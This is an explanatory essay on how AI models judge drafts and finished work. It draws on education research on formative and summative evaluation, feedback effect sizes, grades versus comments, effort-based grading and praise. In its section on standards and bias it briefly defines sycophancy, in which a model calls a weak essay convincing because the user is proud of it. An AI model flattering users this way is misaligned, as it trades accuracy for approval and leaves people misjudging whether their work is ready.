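# How AI should judge drafts and finished work

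## What is being judged when someone shares unfinished work?

People often show AI models work in progress, such as essays, arguments, research papers and computer code. Some want help improving the work, and some want to know whether they can stop. The models are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and reply in ordinary prose. They now comment on drafts, grade essays and decide whether to accept code that other models wrote. Most of the vocabulary for discussing how well they do this comes from education, where researchers have argued since the 1960s about how teachers and outside reviewers should judge work that can still change.

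Suppose a user pastes in four paragraphs arguing that the city should stop charging bus fares. The opening claim is clear and two paragraphs give reasons for it. The draft then has a note in brackets, "deal with cost here", and half a conclusion. The user asks, "Is this good?"

The user might be asking how good the draft is now. It is not very good, because opponents of free buses will start with the cost, and the draft has no reply. The user might be asking whether the draft is ready, which depends on its use. It is ready to show to a friend who knows about transport, but not to send to a newspaper. Or the user might want to know what to do next, which is to find out how much the fares bring in, write the missing paragraph on cost, and leave the wording alone until then. Or the user might have spent a weekend on the draft and want to know whether that was worthwhile. It may well have been,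 if the central idea is sound.

These answers can all be true at once. An AI that replies "Yes, this is a great start!" may be judging the user's effort, but the user may take it to mean the draft is ready and send it off.

The confusion comes easily because of the way "good" works. The description "red book" splits into two independent facts, that the thing is a book and that it is red. In *Good and Evil*, Geach called an adjective attributive when the description does not split like this. "Good" is the standard example, because nobody can say whether a thing is good without knowing what it is a good example of. Schroeder (2025) points out in *Supplement to Value Theory* that a thing can belong to two kinds and be a good example of only one. The bus essay may be a good first draft, but if the user submits it tonight, it will also be a poor submission.

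### Judging to improve and judging to decide

The philosopher Michael Scriven named two purposes of evaluation in a 1967 essay on evaluating school curricula. Scriven (1972), in *Die Methodologie der Evaluation*, the German translation of that essay, held that the basic goal of evaluation is always to find out how good something is, whether it is a coffee machine, a plan for a house or a curriculum. People use the answer for different purposes. In formative evaluation, the findings stay with the people developing the curriculum, who use them to improve it. In summative evaluation, the findings go to outsiders, such as school officials who must decide whether the finished curriculum improves on the alternatives enough to justify its cost.

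Scriven used the terms "formative" and "summative" for evaluating programmes. Benjamin Bloom applied them to students in 1969, and "formative assessment" later became the usual phrase (Bennett, 2011, *Formative assessment*). Formative assessment means judging work to improve it while it can still change. Summative assessment means judging finished work against a standard to grade, accept or reject it.

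The same piece of work can be evaluated formatively or summatively. In *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, Clinton and Hattie (2024) repeat the evaluator Robert Stake's analogy that a cook tasting the soup is doing formative evaluation, while the guests tasting it are doing summative evaluation. A single judgement can also serve both purposes. A Michelin inspector's opinion of a restaurant is summative for readers of the guide and formative for the chef. If a newspaper editor rejects the bus essay with two lines of explanation, the rejection is summative, but the user who rewrites the essay based on those lines is using it formatively.

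The assessment researcher Royce Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, distinguished formative from summative assessment by purpose and effect, not timing. Clinton and Hattie would go further and drop the phrase "formative assessment", because it encourages teachers to think that there are two types of test when there are only two uses of a result. The phrase is probably too common to drop now, but the warning applies to AI too. The timing of a request is a poor guide to what a user needs. Clinton and Hattie mention formative evaluations that become summative by default, because a budget decision is due and the decision-maker has no other evidence. Something similar happens when a user asks for "a few comments" an hour before a deadline.

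Scriven's later *Formative, Preformative, and Proformative Evaluation* describes a further purpose, ascriptive evaluation, which aims only to add to what people know about a thing's value, without improving it or deciding what to do with it. That covers the user who simply wants to know how good the text is now. Scriven's categories don't cover the question about effort, because it concerns the writer and the weekend rather than the essay. Sadler shows what can happen when judgments of effort and of the work are mixed. Some teachers give partial credit for a well-made answer to the wrong question, as a concession to a hardworking student. Sadler thought this does harm in the long run, since students then have less reason to attempt the task the teacher set. The question about effort deserves its own answer, separate from the grade.

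Scriven spent decades opposing the idea that formative assessment is the gentle kind, and Clinton and Hattie list that idea among the fallacies, because a careless reading of an early version leads the developers to make the wrong corrections. Scriven also wanted formative evaluators to provide "early-warning summative", telling a team during development if the product looks likely to fail at the end. If the city has no way to replace the fare income, the AI should tell the user with the bus essay before they spend another weekend on the prose.

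For the same reason, Scriven thought that good formative evaluation needs an overall judgement as well as comments on particular strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers often leave out the overall judgement. Scriven's explanation was that it feels closer to criticism of the person and offers no praise for one part to soften the criticism of another. But leaving it out doesn't stop others from forming one. *Evaluation Revolutions* (Scriven, 2015) gives the example of two American institutions, St. John's and the University of California at Santa Cruz, which long refused to give grades and had committees write accounts of each student's achievements. The next person who had to compare candidates, often Scriven, would convert the prose into a grade anyway, almost certainly less well than the committee could have done. A user who gets a page of comments and no verdict is left to work one out in much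 the same way, probably less well than the reviewer could have.

### Sadler's three conditions for improvement

Sadler asked why students often fail to improve even when teachers give them regular and accurate judgements of their work. Part of the answer lies in what counts as feedback. Sadler adopted a definition from the management scholar Arkalgud Ramaprasad, in which information about the gap between the actual level of something and a reference level is feedback only if someone uses it to alter the gap. Sadler called information that nobody can act on "dangling data", and a bare grade is often an example.

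For the gap to close, Sadler argued, the learner has to meet three conditions:

- have a concept of the standard they are aiming for;
- compare the present work with that standard;
- take action that goes some way towards closing the gap.

These are not steps to take in order. The learner has to meet all of them at once, during the writing itself. In the bus example, the user needs to know that a persuasive opinion piece answers the strongest objection, to see that this one does not, and to be able to find the fare figures and build a reply from them. If the AI says only that the argument "could be more persuasive", it is assuming that the user can already do all of this. Sadler warned in a later article that teachers cannot simply assume students will know what to do with feedback. (Which kinds of comment do help is a matter for experiments.)

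Sadler observed that a grader only has to hold a standard and compare the work with it, so someone can judge essays well without knowing how to repair one. The reverse problem comes up more often with AI than it did with teachers. A model can write the missing paragraph itself, which fixes the text but leaves the writer no better able to fix the next one. Sadler saw dependence on the teacher as a failure, because the aim was to turn students into competent judges of their own work. That aim doesn't apply to every user of AI. Someone applying for a parking permit wants a good letter and has no wish to become a better letter writer. An AI therefore needs to know whether it is there to improve the text or the writer's ability, and it can't tell from the question "is this good?"

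Sadler collected at least 50 criteria from published work on judging written composition, from spelling to "flair". Many overlap, and most are what Sadler called fuzzy, with no sharp line between meeting them and missing them. No judge can apply them all at once. Competent teachers keep most of them in the background and focus on one when a piece of work seriously violates it. Sadler also described how an essay can be acceptable on each criterion and still be unsatisfactory as a whole, because many small shortfalls add up. An AI that finds nothing wrong using a checklist therefore hasn't shown that the essay is ready.

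### Standards, judges and bias

Teachers often judge work by standards they find hard to put into words. Sadler recommended conveying these standards through written descriptions of each level of quality, examples of work at that level, or preferably both. People still use both methods when they set up AI grading.

A rubric is a written scoring standard with criteria and levels. One line of a rubric for the bus essay might award two points for answering the cost objection with figures, one for mentioning cost and none for ignoring it. Some rubrics include a reference answer that would earn full marks, such as an essay on free buses that the teacher considers excellent. Sadler thought that one example is never enough to convey a standard, since students need to see that work of the same quality can take different forms. A grader with a single reference answer may likewise assume that every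 good essay must resemble it.

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or accepts work produced by a person or another model. For example, it might read the bus essay alongside the rubric and return "4 out of 6", or decide whether a programmer's change can go into a shared codebase. In 1989 Sadler expected that automating formative assessment of complex work would be difficult if not impossible, because the criteria are so numerous, entangled and fuzzy. Models now produce comments on complex work in seconds, so his forecast about feasibility has not held up well, but his reasons for it are still good reasons to check the comments.

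Leniency is a systematic tendency to score work higher, or accept it more often, than a reference judgement does. If experienced teachers give a set of essays 3 on average and the model gives the same essays 4, the model is lenient. Severity is the opposite tendency. One generous mark doesn't make a model lenient, and neither does a high average if the essays are excellent. Sadler noted that human graders also drift towards severity or leniency depending on the order in which they read, and that for work of this kind a qualitative judgement can ultimately be checked only against another qualitative judgement. A model is therefore lenient or severe only in comparison with certain people using a certain standard.

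Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy to please users. A model is sycophantic if it calls the bus essay convincing because the user has said they are proud of it. Sycophancy can cause leniency, but a model can also be lenient when it has nobody to please, such as when it marks anonymous scripts.

Readiness is whether a piece of work meets the standard for a named next step, such as sharing, submitting or merging it. If nobody names the step, there is no standard to judge the work against.

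### Approving weak work and never finishing good work

An AI judging whether work is ready can make two kinds of error. It can accept work that does not meet the standard, which is false acceptance, or reject work that does, which is false rejection. Telling the user to send the bus essay to the newspaper while the cost paragraph is still missing would be a false acceptance.

Kindness can lead to false acceptance. In the 1967 essay, Scriven was already worried about well-meaning people who try to calm teachers' fear of evaluation by playing down its judging function and distorting its results. He thought this did too much damage to education to be justified. Mistaking progress for adequacy can also lead to false acceptance. Clinton and Hattie call improvement "a weak yardstick", because a draft can be much better than the last one and still fall well short. An AI may have watched an essay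 improve through six versions, but it can't tell from that improvement alone whether the seventh is good enough.

False rejection is harder to spot because an AI helping with a draft seldom rejects anything outright and instead offers more suggestions. It can nearly always find something to improve, since it has 50 criteria to choose from and, as Sadler noted, improvements in some directions can expose old weaknesses or create new ones in others. Sommers (1982), in *Responding to Student Writing*, wrote that teachers' comments create a motive for doing something different in the next draft. Comments on a draft are meant to do this, but the same comment on a finished essay turns it back into a draft, and a user who trusts the AI may keep revising long after the changes have stopped mattering.

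This does harm beyond wasting time. Sadler described how, when teachers raise expectations faster than students improve, the students feel little accomplishment even as they get better, take each attempt less seriously and eventually give up. Scriven warned that professional evaluators can be critical enough to endanger a productive team's work. He suggested that a project leader might at first pass on only the fundamental and serious criticisms and hold back the rest until a full revision. An AI talking directly to a user has no project leader in between, so it would have to decide for itself which criticisms to raise first and which to hold back.

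If a judge becomes stricter across the board without getting better at telling good work from bad, it will pass fewer weak essays but fail more good ones. Which error matters more depends on what happens to the work next. If the user shows the bus essay to a friend too early, the friend loses ten minutes. But merging a faulty change into a hospital's prescription software is much worse than putting the programmer through a few unnecessary rounds of revision.

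## What kind of feedback improves a draft?

Feedback improves people's performance on average, but it often makes it worse. In the meta-analysis *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) combined 607 measured effects of feedback from many studies, many of them from outside schools. The average effect was an improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the interventions lowered performance. Researchers had seen such failures since the start of the twentieth century and had mostly ignored them.

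### How much feedback helps

An effect size expresses the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

d = (average with feedback − average without feedback) / standard deviation

Suppose essays in a large course average 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. If feedback had an effect of half a standard deviation, it would raise the average to 65. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the feedback group would outscore about 69% of the students who got no feedback. That gain is worthwhile, but the two groups' scores would still overlap a great deal. In a random pair with one student from each group, the student who got feedback would have the better essay only about 64% of the time.

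*The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) gave a much higher average effect of 0.79, about twice the typical effect of the other things Hattie had compared, such as homework and class size. The figure became famous, but it is an average of 12 earlier meta-analyses of classroom feedback, and averaging meta-analyses can count the same study several times.

Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, went back to the individual studies, removed duplicates and gave more weight to the more precise results. They pooled 994 effects from 435 educational studies, with about 61,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations. The average fell to 0.48 when they removed 35 extreme results. The strangest of these came from a review of music as a reward for pupils, which listed two effects of more than 10 standard deviations. Wisniewski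 and colleagues could not work out how the reviewer had calculated them.

Even 0.48 may be a little high. Studies with a control group averaged 0.42. Studies that only compared the same students before and after averaged 0.63, but some of that improvement may be ordinary learning rather than an effect of feedback. Journal articles averaged 0.49 and dissertations 0.36, probably because disappointing results are less likely to be published in a journal.

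The average effect is about half a standard deviation, but that average predicts little about any particular comment. In this analysis, 17% of the effects were negative, and most of the variation reflected real differences between studies, not chance. That share is lower than Kluger and DeNisi's, perhaps partly because Wisniewski and colleagues left out studies from outside education.

The research is also old. The median effect in the 2020 analysis dates from 1985, long before chatbots could comment on an essay. But delivering feedback by computer doesn't seem to change the average effect much. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) found an effect of 0.41 across 116 tests of feedback in digital learning environments.

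### Where the comment directs attention

Kluger and DeNisi attributed the failures to the way feedback directs attention. It can make a person focus on the details of the task, on how hard they are trying, or on themselves. They argued that feedback works less well as attention moves from the task towards the self. If an AI tells the user with the bus essay that the draft ignores the cost of free buses, the user will probably think about cost. If it says that the draft falls short of what a strong writer would produce, the user may instead dwell on whether they are a strong writer.

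Their breakdown of the results, which Hattie and Timperley reprint, fits this account. Feedback that threatened self-esteem had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.47 when there was little threat. Feedback that discouraged the learner had an effect of −0.14. Praise had an effect of only 0.09, although research on praise has its own complications. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so these results support the explanation but don't prove it.

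In the same breakdown, feedback had an effect of 0.55 on simple tasks and 0.03 on very complex ones. That should worry anyone who comments on essays, because writing a persuasive argument is a complex task, and a writer can understand a comment without being able to carry it out.

Hattie and Timperley sorted feedback into four levels, according to what it is about:

- The task level covers whether the work is right and what it lacks. Their example is "You need to include more about the Treaty of Versailles."
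- The process level covers how the person does the work, such as the strategy they use to find errors or revise a description.
- The self-regulation level covers how people check and direct their own work. A teacher might remind a student that they already know what an opening needs, and ask them to check their first paragraph for it.
- The self level covers the person, as in "You are a great student."

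For the bus essay, the AI could comment on the task by saying that the draft doesn't answer the cost objection. It could comment on the process by suggesting that the user list what an opponent would say before planning the paragraphs. To prompt self-regulation, it could ask the user to reread the draft as a city treasurer would and mark the first sentence a treasurer would dispute. "You're clearly a talented writer" is a comment on the self and gives the user nothing to change.

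Hattie and Timperley thought comments about the self were the least effective, and comments about process and self-regulation were powerful for deeper learning. Task comments helped most when the learner could use them to improve a strategy. They based this ranking on many separate studies, not on one experiment that compared all four kinds of comment. Most of those studies measured learning, so a task comment may help someone who only wants this one essay fixed more than the ranking implies.

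### Why information matters, and when there is too much

Wisniewski and colleagues divided feedback by how much information it gives. Rewards and punishments, which give very little, had an average effect of 0.24. Corrective feedback, which typically tells learners whether they are right and gives the correct answer, had an effect of 0.46. What they called high-information feedback, which also helps learners monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation as they work, had an effect of 0.99. At its best, it helps learners understand what mistake they made, why, and how to avoid it next time.

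The 0.99 is less reliable than it looks, because it rests on 42 effects that still varied widely and the researchers categorised the studies by reading their abstracts. The ordering is still plausible, and the bus example illustrates it. The user learns almost nothing from "6 out of 10", whereas "There is no reply to the cost objection" identifies the gap. To help with this draft and probably the next one, the AI could also point out that every paragraph gives a reason in favour and none starts from an opponent's concern. It could suggest finding the fare income first and then checking the other claims for the same weakness.

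Adding words to feedback doesn't always make it more informative, however. Hattie and Timperley describe an experiment by Kulhavy and colleagues in which students read passages and answered multiple-choice questions. Students who were given only the correct answers did better afterwards than students who were also told why the other choices were wrong. Perhaps the explanations made the wrong answers stick in their memory, or perhaps the students skimmed them. Very specific comments on small points can also distract from a larger problem. An AI can produce 40 accurate comments on a four-paragraph essay in a few seconds, and the important one about cost could easily get lost among them.

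Comments can also be informative about the wrong thing. Hattie and Timperley cite classrooms where pupils were meant to create a mood in a story, but teachers commented on spelling, presentation and length. Those comments may all have been accurate, but they didn't help pupils create a mood.

Hattie and Timperley held that feedback works best when it corrects a faulty interpretation, and that a learner who lacks the necessary knowledge needs instruction instead. If the user has the fare income figure but has misread it as profit, a comment will fix the problem. If they don't know how cities pay for buses, the AI should explain that before asking for a stronger paragraph.

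### Does a grade cancel the comment?

Guskey (2019), in *Grades Versus Comments*, notes that people who advise teachers to give comments without grades typically cite a single study from 1988. Many teachers have heard this advice, and the reason given is that students who see a grade ignore everything else. The study is a good experiment, but its conditions were quite different from those of a person revising an essay.

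In *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, Butler (1988) randomly assigned 12 classes of Israeli fifth and sixth graders, with an average age of nearly 12, to three conditions of four classes each. Pupils got comments on their work, grades, or both. Butler analysed the results of 132 pupils from the top and bottom quarters of their classes.

The pupils did two short tasks in each of three sessions. In one, they built words from a set of letters. In the other, they came up with as many varied and original ideas as they could, such as uses for an object. Two days later they got their work back with the comment, the grade or both, and then did new tasks, expecting the same kind of evaluation. Three hours after that, they got the second set back and did a third, knowing that nobody would evaluate it.

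Each comment was a single sentence that named something the pupil had done adequately and suggested one improvement, such as "maybe it is possible to think of more long words." The grades ran from 40 to 99 on a bell curve, and the experimenters told the pupils that the grades compared them with their classmates.

The tasks in the first and third sessions were equally difficult. Average scores changed like this between them:

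| Feedback | Words, high achievers | Words, low achievers | Ideas, high achievers | Ideas, low achievers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 18.8 → 24.3 | 10.1 → 13.5 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 10.3 → 14.3 |
| Grade only | 19.6 → 16.5 | 9.9 → 8.6 | 19.7 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 8.5 |
| Grade and comment | 19.6 → 11.8 | 9.6 → 5.8 | 18.7 → 15.0 | 10.1 → 9.2 |

Pupils who got only a comment improved by around a third. Average scores fell in the groups that got a grade, with or without a comment, although some pupils in those groups improved on parts of the tasks. By the third session, pupils who got only comments rated their interest at about 6.5 out of 7, while the other two groups rated theirs between 4 and 5. High achievers who got only grades kept up their interest and word scores in the second session, when they expected another grade, but both dropped once no more grades were coming.

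Butler also checked whether the pupils had used the comments. Of those who got only a comment suggesting more short words, 87% wrote more short words in the third session and 27% wrote more long ones. Among pupils who got a grade as well, the suggestion made hardly any difference to what they improved. When Butler asked these pupils to recall their grade and comment, only 45% remembered any part of the comment.

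Butler explained this with a distinction between task-involvement, where people want to master the task, and ego-involvement, where they want to look capable or avoid looking incapable. A grade that ranks pupils against each other makes them ego-involved, even when a comment comes with it.

That is good evidence that these grades distracted pupils from these comments, but the results don't fit a simple cancelling effect. Pupils who got both a grade and a comment did as well as pupils who got only a grade on the ideas task, but significantly worse on the word task, which Butler had not predicted. If the grade had only cancelled the comment, the two groups should have done equally well on both tasks. Butler also assigned feedback to whole classes, so anything unusual about four classes could look like an effect of the feedback. Analysing the pupils as individuals then made the results seem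 more certain than they are.

The experiment also didn't test revision, because the pupils never returned to the same piece of work. The comments they received contained nothing beyond the criteria that every pupil had already heard, so the grade may have been the only new information. The grade was also competitive, and a score for how well an essay meets a written standard might not cause the same worries about classmates.

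An older experiment points the other way. In 1958 Ellis Page had teachers in 74 classrooms return tests with a grade alone, a grade with a standard comment, or a grade with an individual comment. According to Phi Delta Kappan, a magazine for educators, students who got standard comments did better afterwards than those who got only a grade, and those who got individual comments did better still. So comments helped even when they came with a grade. But no group got comments without grades, so the experiment can't show whether comments would have worked better alone. In *Response to Assessment Feedback*, Lipnevich and Smith (2008) also thought the study had serious methodological flaws.

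Lipnevich and Smith's own experiment is closer to asking an AI about a draft. 464 American college students wrote an essay for an introductory psychology course and later revised it. One group got no detailed feedback, one got detailed comments they believed came from the instructor, and one got detailed comments they believed came from a computer. Within each group, some students also saw a provisional grade, some got a sentence of praise, some got both, and some got neither.

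The detailed comments were strongly associated with better revisions, and they worked best without a grade or praise. Seeing a grade tended to lower the quality of the revision, though less so when praise came with it. But the grade did not cancel the benefit of good comments. It made little difference whether students thought the feedback came from the instructor or a computer. Unlike the Israeli pupils, these students had detailed advice about a text they were about to rewrite.

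For finished work, showing a grade seems to have a smaller effect that doesn't last as long. In *Should You Show the Grade?*, Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias (2026) studied 99 secondary school pupils in four history classes in Madrid. Over two months the pupils completed four tasks and got written comments on each. In one phase they also saw their grades, and in another they knew teachers were recording grades but didn't see them.

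Pupils performed worse and felt more anxious and disappointed when grades were introduced after a period without them, and they performed better when grades were removed. Both effects had faded by the second task in each phase, so the change seems to have unsettled the pupils more than the grades did. Because each task covered new material and nobody revised anything, Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias keep their finding separate from the research on drafts, where they think the evidence that grades distract from comments is fairly clear.

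Grades may have some value when the alternative is no feedback. Ohio State University reported that in educational psychologist Alison Koenka's study of a high-stakes test, students who got grades with written comments gained more in motivation than students who got no feedback. But an AI can always comment on a draft, so few people asking one for feedback have to choose between a grade and nothing.

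### Ideas first, wording later?

What a comment should cover also depends on how finished the draft is. In the early 1980s, Nancy Sommers and two colleagues studied how 35 university teachers responded to student essays. Sommers found that teachers commented on first drafts as if they were finished. They corrected sentences and also asked the student to rethink the paragraph containing them. A student who followed both instructions would be polishing sentences while replacing them. Many of the comments were also so general that they would have fit any essay.

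Sommers typed one essay into Writer's Workbench, an early program that analysed style, and got suggestions within minutes. Sommers found their language calm and reasonable compared with the hostility of many teachers' comments. But the suggestions covered only the surface of the text, where a first draft least needs help.

Sommers wanted teachers to respond to a first draft by questioning its ideas and structure, and to leave editing for later. This became standard advice in the teaching of writing. The AI could spend its first reply improving the rhythm of the bus essay's second paragraph, but that work is wasted if the paragraph later has to be cut. The user may also be reluctant to cut it because it now sounds so good.

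Direct tests give less clear support for commenting on content before grammar than the usual advice suggests. Fathman and Whalley (1990), in *Teacher Response to Student Writing*, had 72 college students learning English write a story from a series of pictures and rewrite it a few days later. One group got feedback on grammar, one on content, one on both, and one got none. All four groups improved their content, but only the students whose teachers had marked their grammar errors made significant gains in grammar. Students who got both kinds of feedback at once improved in both respects, with no sign that the grammar marks had kept them from improving the content.

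Ashwell (2000), in *Patterns of Teacher Response to Student Writing in a Multiple-Draft Composition Classroom*, tested the recommended sequence of commenting on content first and form second with university students in Japan who wrote three drafts in English. One group got comments in that order, one got them in the reverse order, one got a mixture both times, and a control group got none. Ashwell found no significant difference between the three feedback patterns in accuracy or content quality. Students relied heavily on the corrections to form, while the comments on content had only a moderate effect on their revisions.

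Neither experiment shows that order never matters. Both were small, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. Both also involved language learners, for whom grammar is a larger part of the work than for fluent writers. In the first study, the pictures set the story, so there was little to restructure. Its content comments were also fairly general, and the research on information suggests that such comments help little.

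The main reason to follow the advice is therefore that it saves effort, which is still a good reason when a paragraph may be cut. It is a weaker reason to say nothing about wording when the structure is sound, or when one unclear sentence hides what the writer means. An AI could reasonably tell the user with the bus essay to leave the style alone for now and, in the same reply, mention that "free" in the first line might mean free for everyone or only for residents. That is really a comment on the argument, because who rides free affects the cost.

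This assumes the AI knows what stage the draft has reached. In the bus essay, the bracketed note "deal with cost here" makes the stage obvious. It's harder to tell from a tidy draft, especially now that writers can have a model clean up their sentences before they've settled the argument. If the stage would change the advice, the AI can ask the writer.

### Should a draft receive a score?

When a writer is about to revise a draft, the evidence favours giving detailed comments without a score. Lipnevich and Smith's study is the strongest evidence here because its students revised the same essay after reading the comments. Butler's experiment also supports this approach, but in a narrower situation. Comments can still help when they come with a grade, as they did for students in Lipnevich and Smith's study and in Page's.

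Feedback without a number should still include a verdict, since Scriven criticises reviewers who give comments but no overall judgement. None of these experiments tested a plain statement about readiness. "This isn't ready for the newspaper, because it doesn't answer the cost objection" keeps attention on the task and identifies the next step. A 6 out of 10 does neither, and it invites the user to think about what kind of person they are. A blunt "not ready" might still distract some writers as much as a grade does. Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias warn that a critical comment can sting with or without a number.

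A score makes more sense when the writer has no more revisions to make or has to choose between several finished pieces, or when the user asks for one. Refusing that request would be patronising, and the harm in these studies was too small to justify it. Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias suggest that teachers try holding back a grade for 24 hours while students respond to the comments. An AI doesn't need to make anyone wait a day, but it can mention the missing cost paragraph first and give the 6 out of 10 at the end.

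## How can effort be encouraged without raising the grade?

The simplest way to encourage effort is to give marks for it, and many teachers do. A teacher writing in Education Week (2023) has since concluded that practices like this produced unfair results. The teacher had based 25% of the final grade on "effort/participation", marked homework for completion, and offered up to 25 points of extra credit per unit.

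### Grades that mix effort with achievement

Guskey and Link (2019), in *Exploring the Factors Teachers Consider in Determining Students' Grades*, report that most teachers combine evidence of achievement with their impressions of a student's effort and ability. They call the result a "hodgepodge" grade, a term the assessment researcher Susan Brookhart used in 1991. Brookhart, Guskey, James McMillan and colleagues (2016) reviewed more than 100 years of research in *A Century of Grading Research* and concluded that grades reflect several things teachers value in student work, only one of which is academic achievement.

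The trouble with a hodgepodge grade is that nobody can work backwards from it. Suppose a teacher uses this formula, with both parts marked out of 100:

grade = 0.75 × achievement + 0.25 × effort

If effort counts for a quarter of the grade, a student with 60 for achievement and 100 for effort gets 70, and so does a student with 80 for achievement and 40 for effort. They get the same grade even though the first needs help with the work and the second needs to do more of it. If the pass mark is 65, the first student also passes with work that would have failed on achievement alone.

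Teachers give reasons for counting effort and conduct in grades. *Changes in K-12 Grading Research Since 2016* (Brookhart, 2026) describes a survey in which teachers who counted conduct pointed out that one student's behaviour affects everyone else's learning. In another study, secondary teachers said that they wanted students to succeed and that administrators pressured them over low grades. These are reasons to care about effort and conduct, but they don't explain why a single grade should combine them with the quality of an essay.

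### Three ways to grade the same essay

Standards-based grading keeps effort out of the academic grade and reports it separately. Brookhart cites a definition by Link and Guskey with three principles: report performance on each standard instead of giving one grade for the subject, use only a few categories, and keep academic grades apart from judgements of behaviour. Students still get credit for working hard, and readers of the report can see what each student can do.

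The best evidence Brookhart found for this approach is a randomised trial with 2,736 participants in ninth-grade mathematics. Teachers based final grades on how many learning outcomes a student had mastered, and let students try again for full credit. Students in the programme did better on end-of-course tests. But the trial tested mastery grades and second attempts together, so it can't show how much separating effort from the grade contributes.

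Students can also put in less effort when it doesn't count toward the grade. In a geometry course that Brookhart describes, homework completion counted for 15% of the grade for one cohort and nothing for another. The first cohort completed more homework and scored higher on exams. Some students said they saw homework as optional once it stopped counting. The cohorts may have differed in other ways, but a teacher who stops giving marks for effort may need another way to encourage it.

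Labour-based grading contracts take the opposite approach and base the grade on how much work students do. The writing scholar Asao Inoue is their best-known advocate. At the start of a course, students and teacher agree how much work earns which grade. A student who does all the agreed work typically gets a B, whatever the teacher thinks of the writing, and further work can earn more. The teacher's comments on quality don't affect the grade. Part of Inoue's case is that contracts are fairer, because judgements of quality tend to favour students who grew up with the variety of English that schools reward, whereas any student can in principle do the agreed work. One weakness is that students with jobs or children have less time for the work.

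Ipsative assessment compares a person's work with their own earlier work, as runners compare a time with their personal best. Beginners can do well by improving, and talented students can't rely on ability alone. It suits people who would otherwise always come last, but a large gain can still leave the work well short of the standard, as Clinton and Hattie warned about improvement in general.

Suppose a student wrote the bus essay for a course. The three methods might give these results:

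| Method | Question it answers | Result for the bus essay |
|---|---|---|
| Standards-based grading | How well does the essay meet each standard? | Giving reasons: meets the standard. Answering objections: well below it. Effort, reported separately: high. |
| Labour-based contract | Did the student do the agreed work? | B, because the student handed in a draft on time and commented on two classmates' drafts, as agreed. |
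| Ipsative assessment | Is it better than the student's earlier work? | Much better, because the student's last essay made claims without giving any reasons. |

All three results are fair, but only the first would help a newspaper editor. The B would mislead an editor who took it for a judgement of the writing.

The methods also need different evidence. An AI can compare the essay with a standard by reading it, but it needs an earlier version to judge improvement. It usually can't tell how much labour went into an essay, since a rough page may have taken a weekend to write and another model may have produced a polished one in ten seconds. If the user asks whether a weekend's work was worthwhile, the AI could ask for the draft from before the weekend and say what has changed.

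### Praise for the person, the process or the outcome

Praise can acknowledge effort without adding marks. Like Hattie and Timperley's levels of feedback, types of praise differ in what they are about. Person praise is about who somebody is, process praise is about how they worked ("Listing your reasons before you started writing paid off"), and outcome praise is about the result ("The opening claim is clear"). Corpus and Lepper (2007) suggest that person praise encourages children to explain success by a fixed ability, which leaves them feeling helpless when they fail. Process praise is more likely to lead them to think about effort or strategy, which they can change.

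The best-known test is *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998). In the first of its six studies, 128 fifth graders spent four minutes on a set of ten visual puzzles. An experimenter told every child that they had done very well, then told 41 of them "You must be smart at these problems" and another 41 "You must have worked hard at these problems". The other 46 heard no explanation for their success.

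The children then chose what kind of problem they would like next. Among those praised for intelligence, 67% preferred problems that would let them do well or look smart over problems they would learn a lot from, compared with 8% of those praised for effort and about half of the control group. All the children then tried a much harder set and were told they had done "a lot worse". On a third set, as difficult as the first, the children praised for intelligence solved an average of 0.9 fewer problems than on the first. Those praised for effort solved 1.2 more, and the control group barely changed.

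The second study, with 51 children, found almost the same gap in their choices, 69% against 12%. But when the researchers asked about enjoyment and persistence before any failure, the groups hardly differed. Praise for intelligence may therefore seem harmless until something goes wrong, which for a writer may be the first serious criticism.

These results have become famous, but later evidence for them is weaker. Li and Bates (2019), in *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things*, ran a series of studies with 624 Chinese children aged 9 to 13, the first of which closely repeated Mueller and Dweck's procedure. The type of praise had an only just statistically significant effect on scores after failure (p = .049) and no effect on eight other measures. Even in the original study, praising intelligence made children less keen to continue, but children praised for effort were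 not significantly keener than those who heard no explanation.

In the original experiment, the experimenters told every child that they had solved at least 80% of the problems they had answered. In fact, the children had tried about eight problems on average and solved about five. The praise for effort came with an inflated grade, so the experiment compared two explanations for an apparent success. It can't show how "you must have worked hard" sounds to someone who has just learned that their essay falls short.

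*The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited* (Corpus and Good, 2020) reports that praise for effort can suggest low ability, especially to adolescents. Such praise seems to work mainly for students who think effort and ability go together, and less well for those who think only untalented people have to try hard. Corpus and Good therefore favour praising other parts of the process, such as strategy. For the bus essay, the AI could say that giving each reason its own paragraph made the argument easy to follow. The AI can check that against the text, which it can't do with "you worked hard", and the user can use the same strategy again.

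### When praise helps and when it is too much

Henderlong and Lepper reviewed the research on praise and children's motivation in 2002, and Corpus and Good returned to their conclusions almost two decades later. The review held that sincere praise helps when it does four things:

- It credits success to something the person can control.
- It leaves them feeling that they are working for their own reasons.
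- It makes them feel capable without relying on comparisons with others.
- It conveys standards and expectations they can meet.

Corpus and Good give "If you keep that up, you'll be a math superstar!" as an example of controlling praise, which can make people feel that they are working for the person who praises them. "That's the best score in the class!" may please a child at first, but it teaches them to judge success by whether they beat their classmates.

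The condition about standards helps explain why inflated praise can backfire. Corpus and Good describe research by Eddie Brummelman and colleagues on comments such as "That's an incredibly beautiful drawing". Children with low self-esteem who got inflated praise tended to avoid challenges afterwards, presumably because the praise implied a standard they doubted they could keep meeting. Adults also seem to give these children more inflated praise, probably hoping to help, so the children who get the most of it may be the ones it harms.

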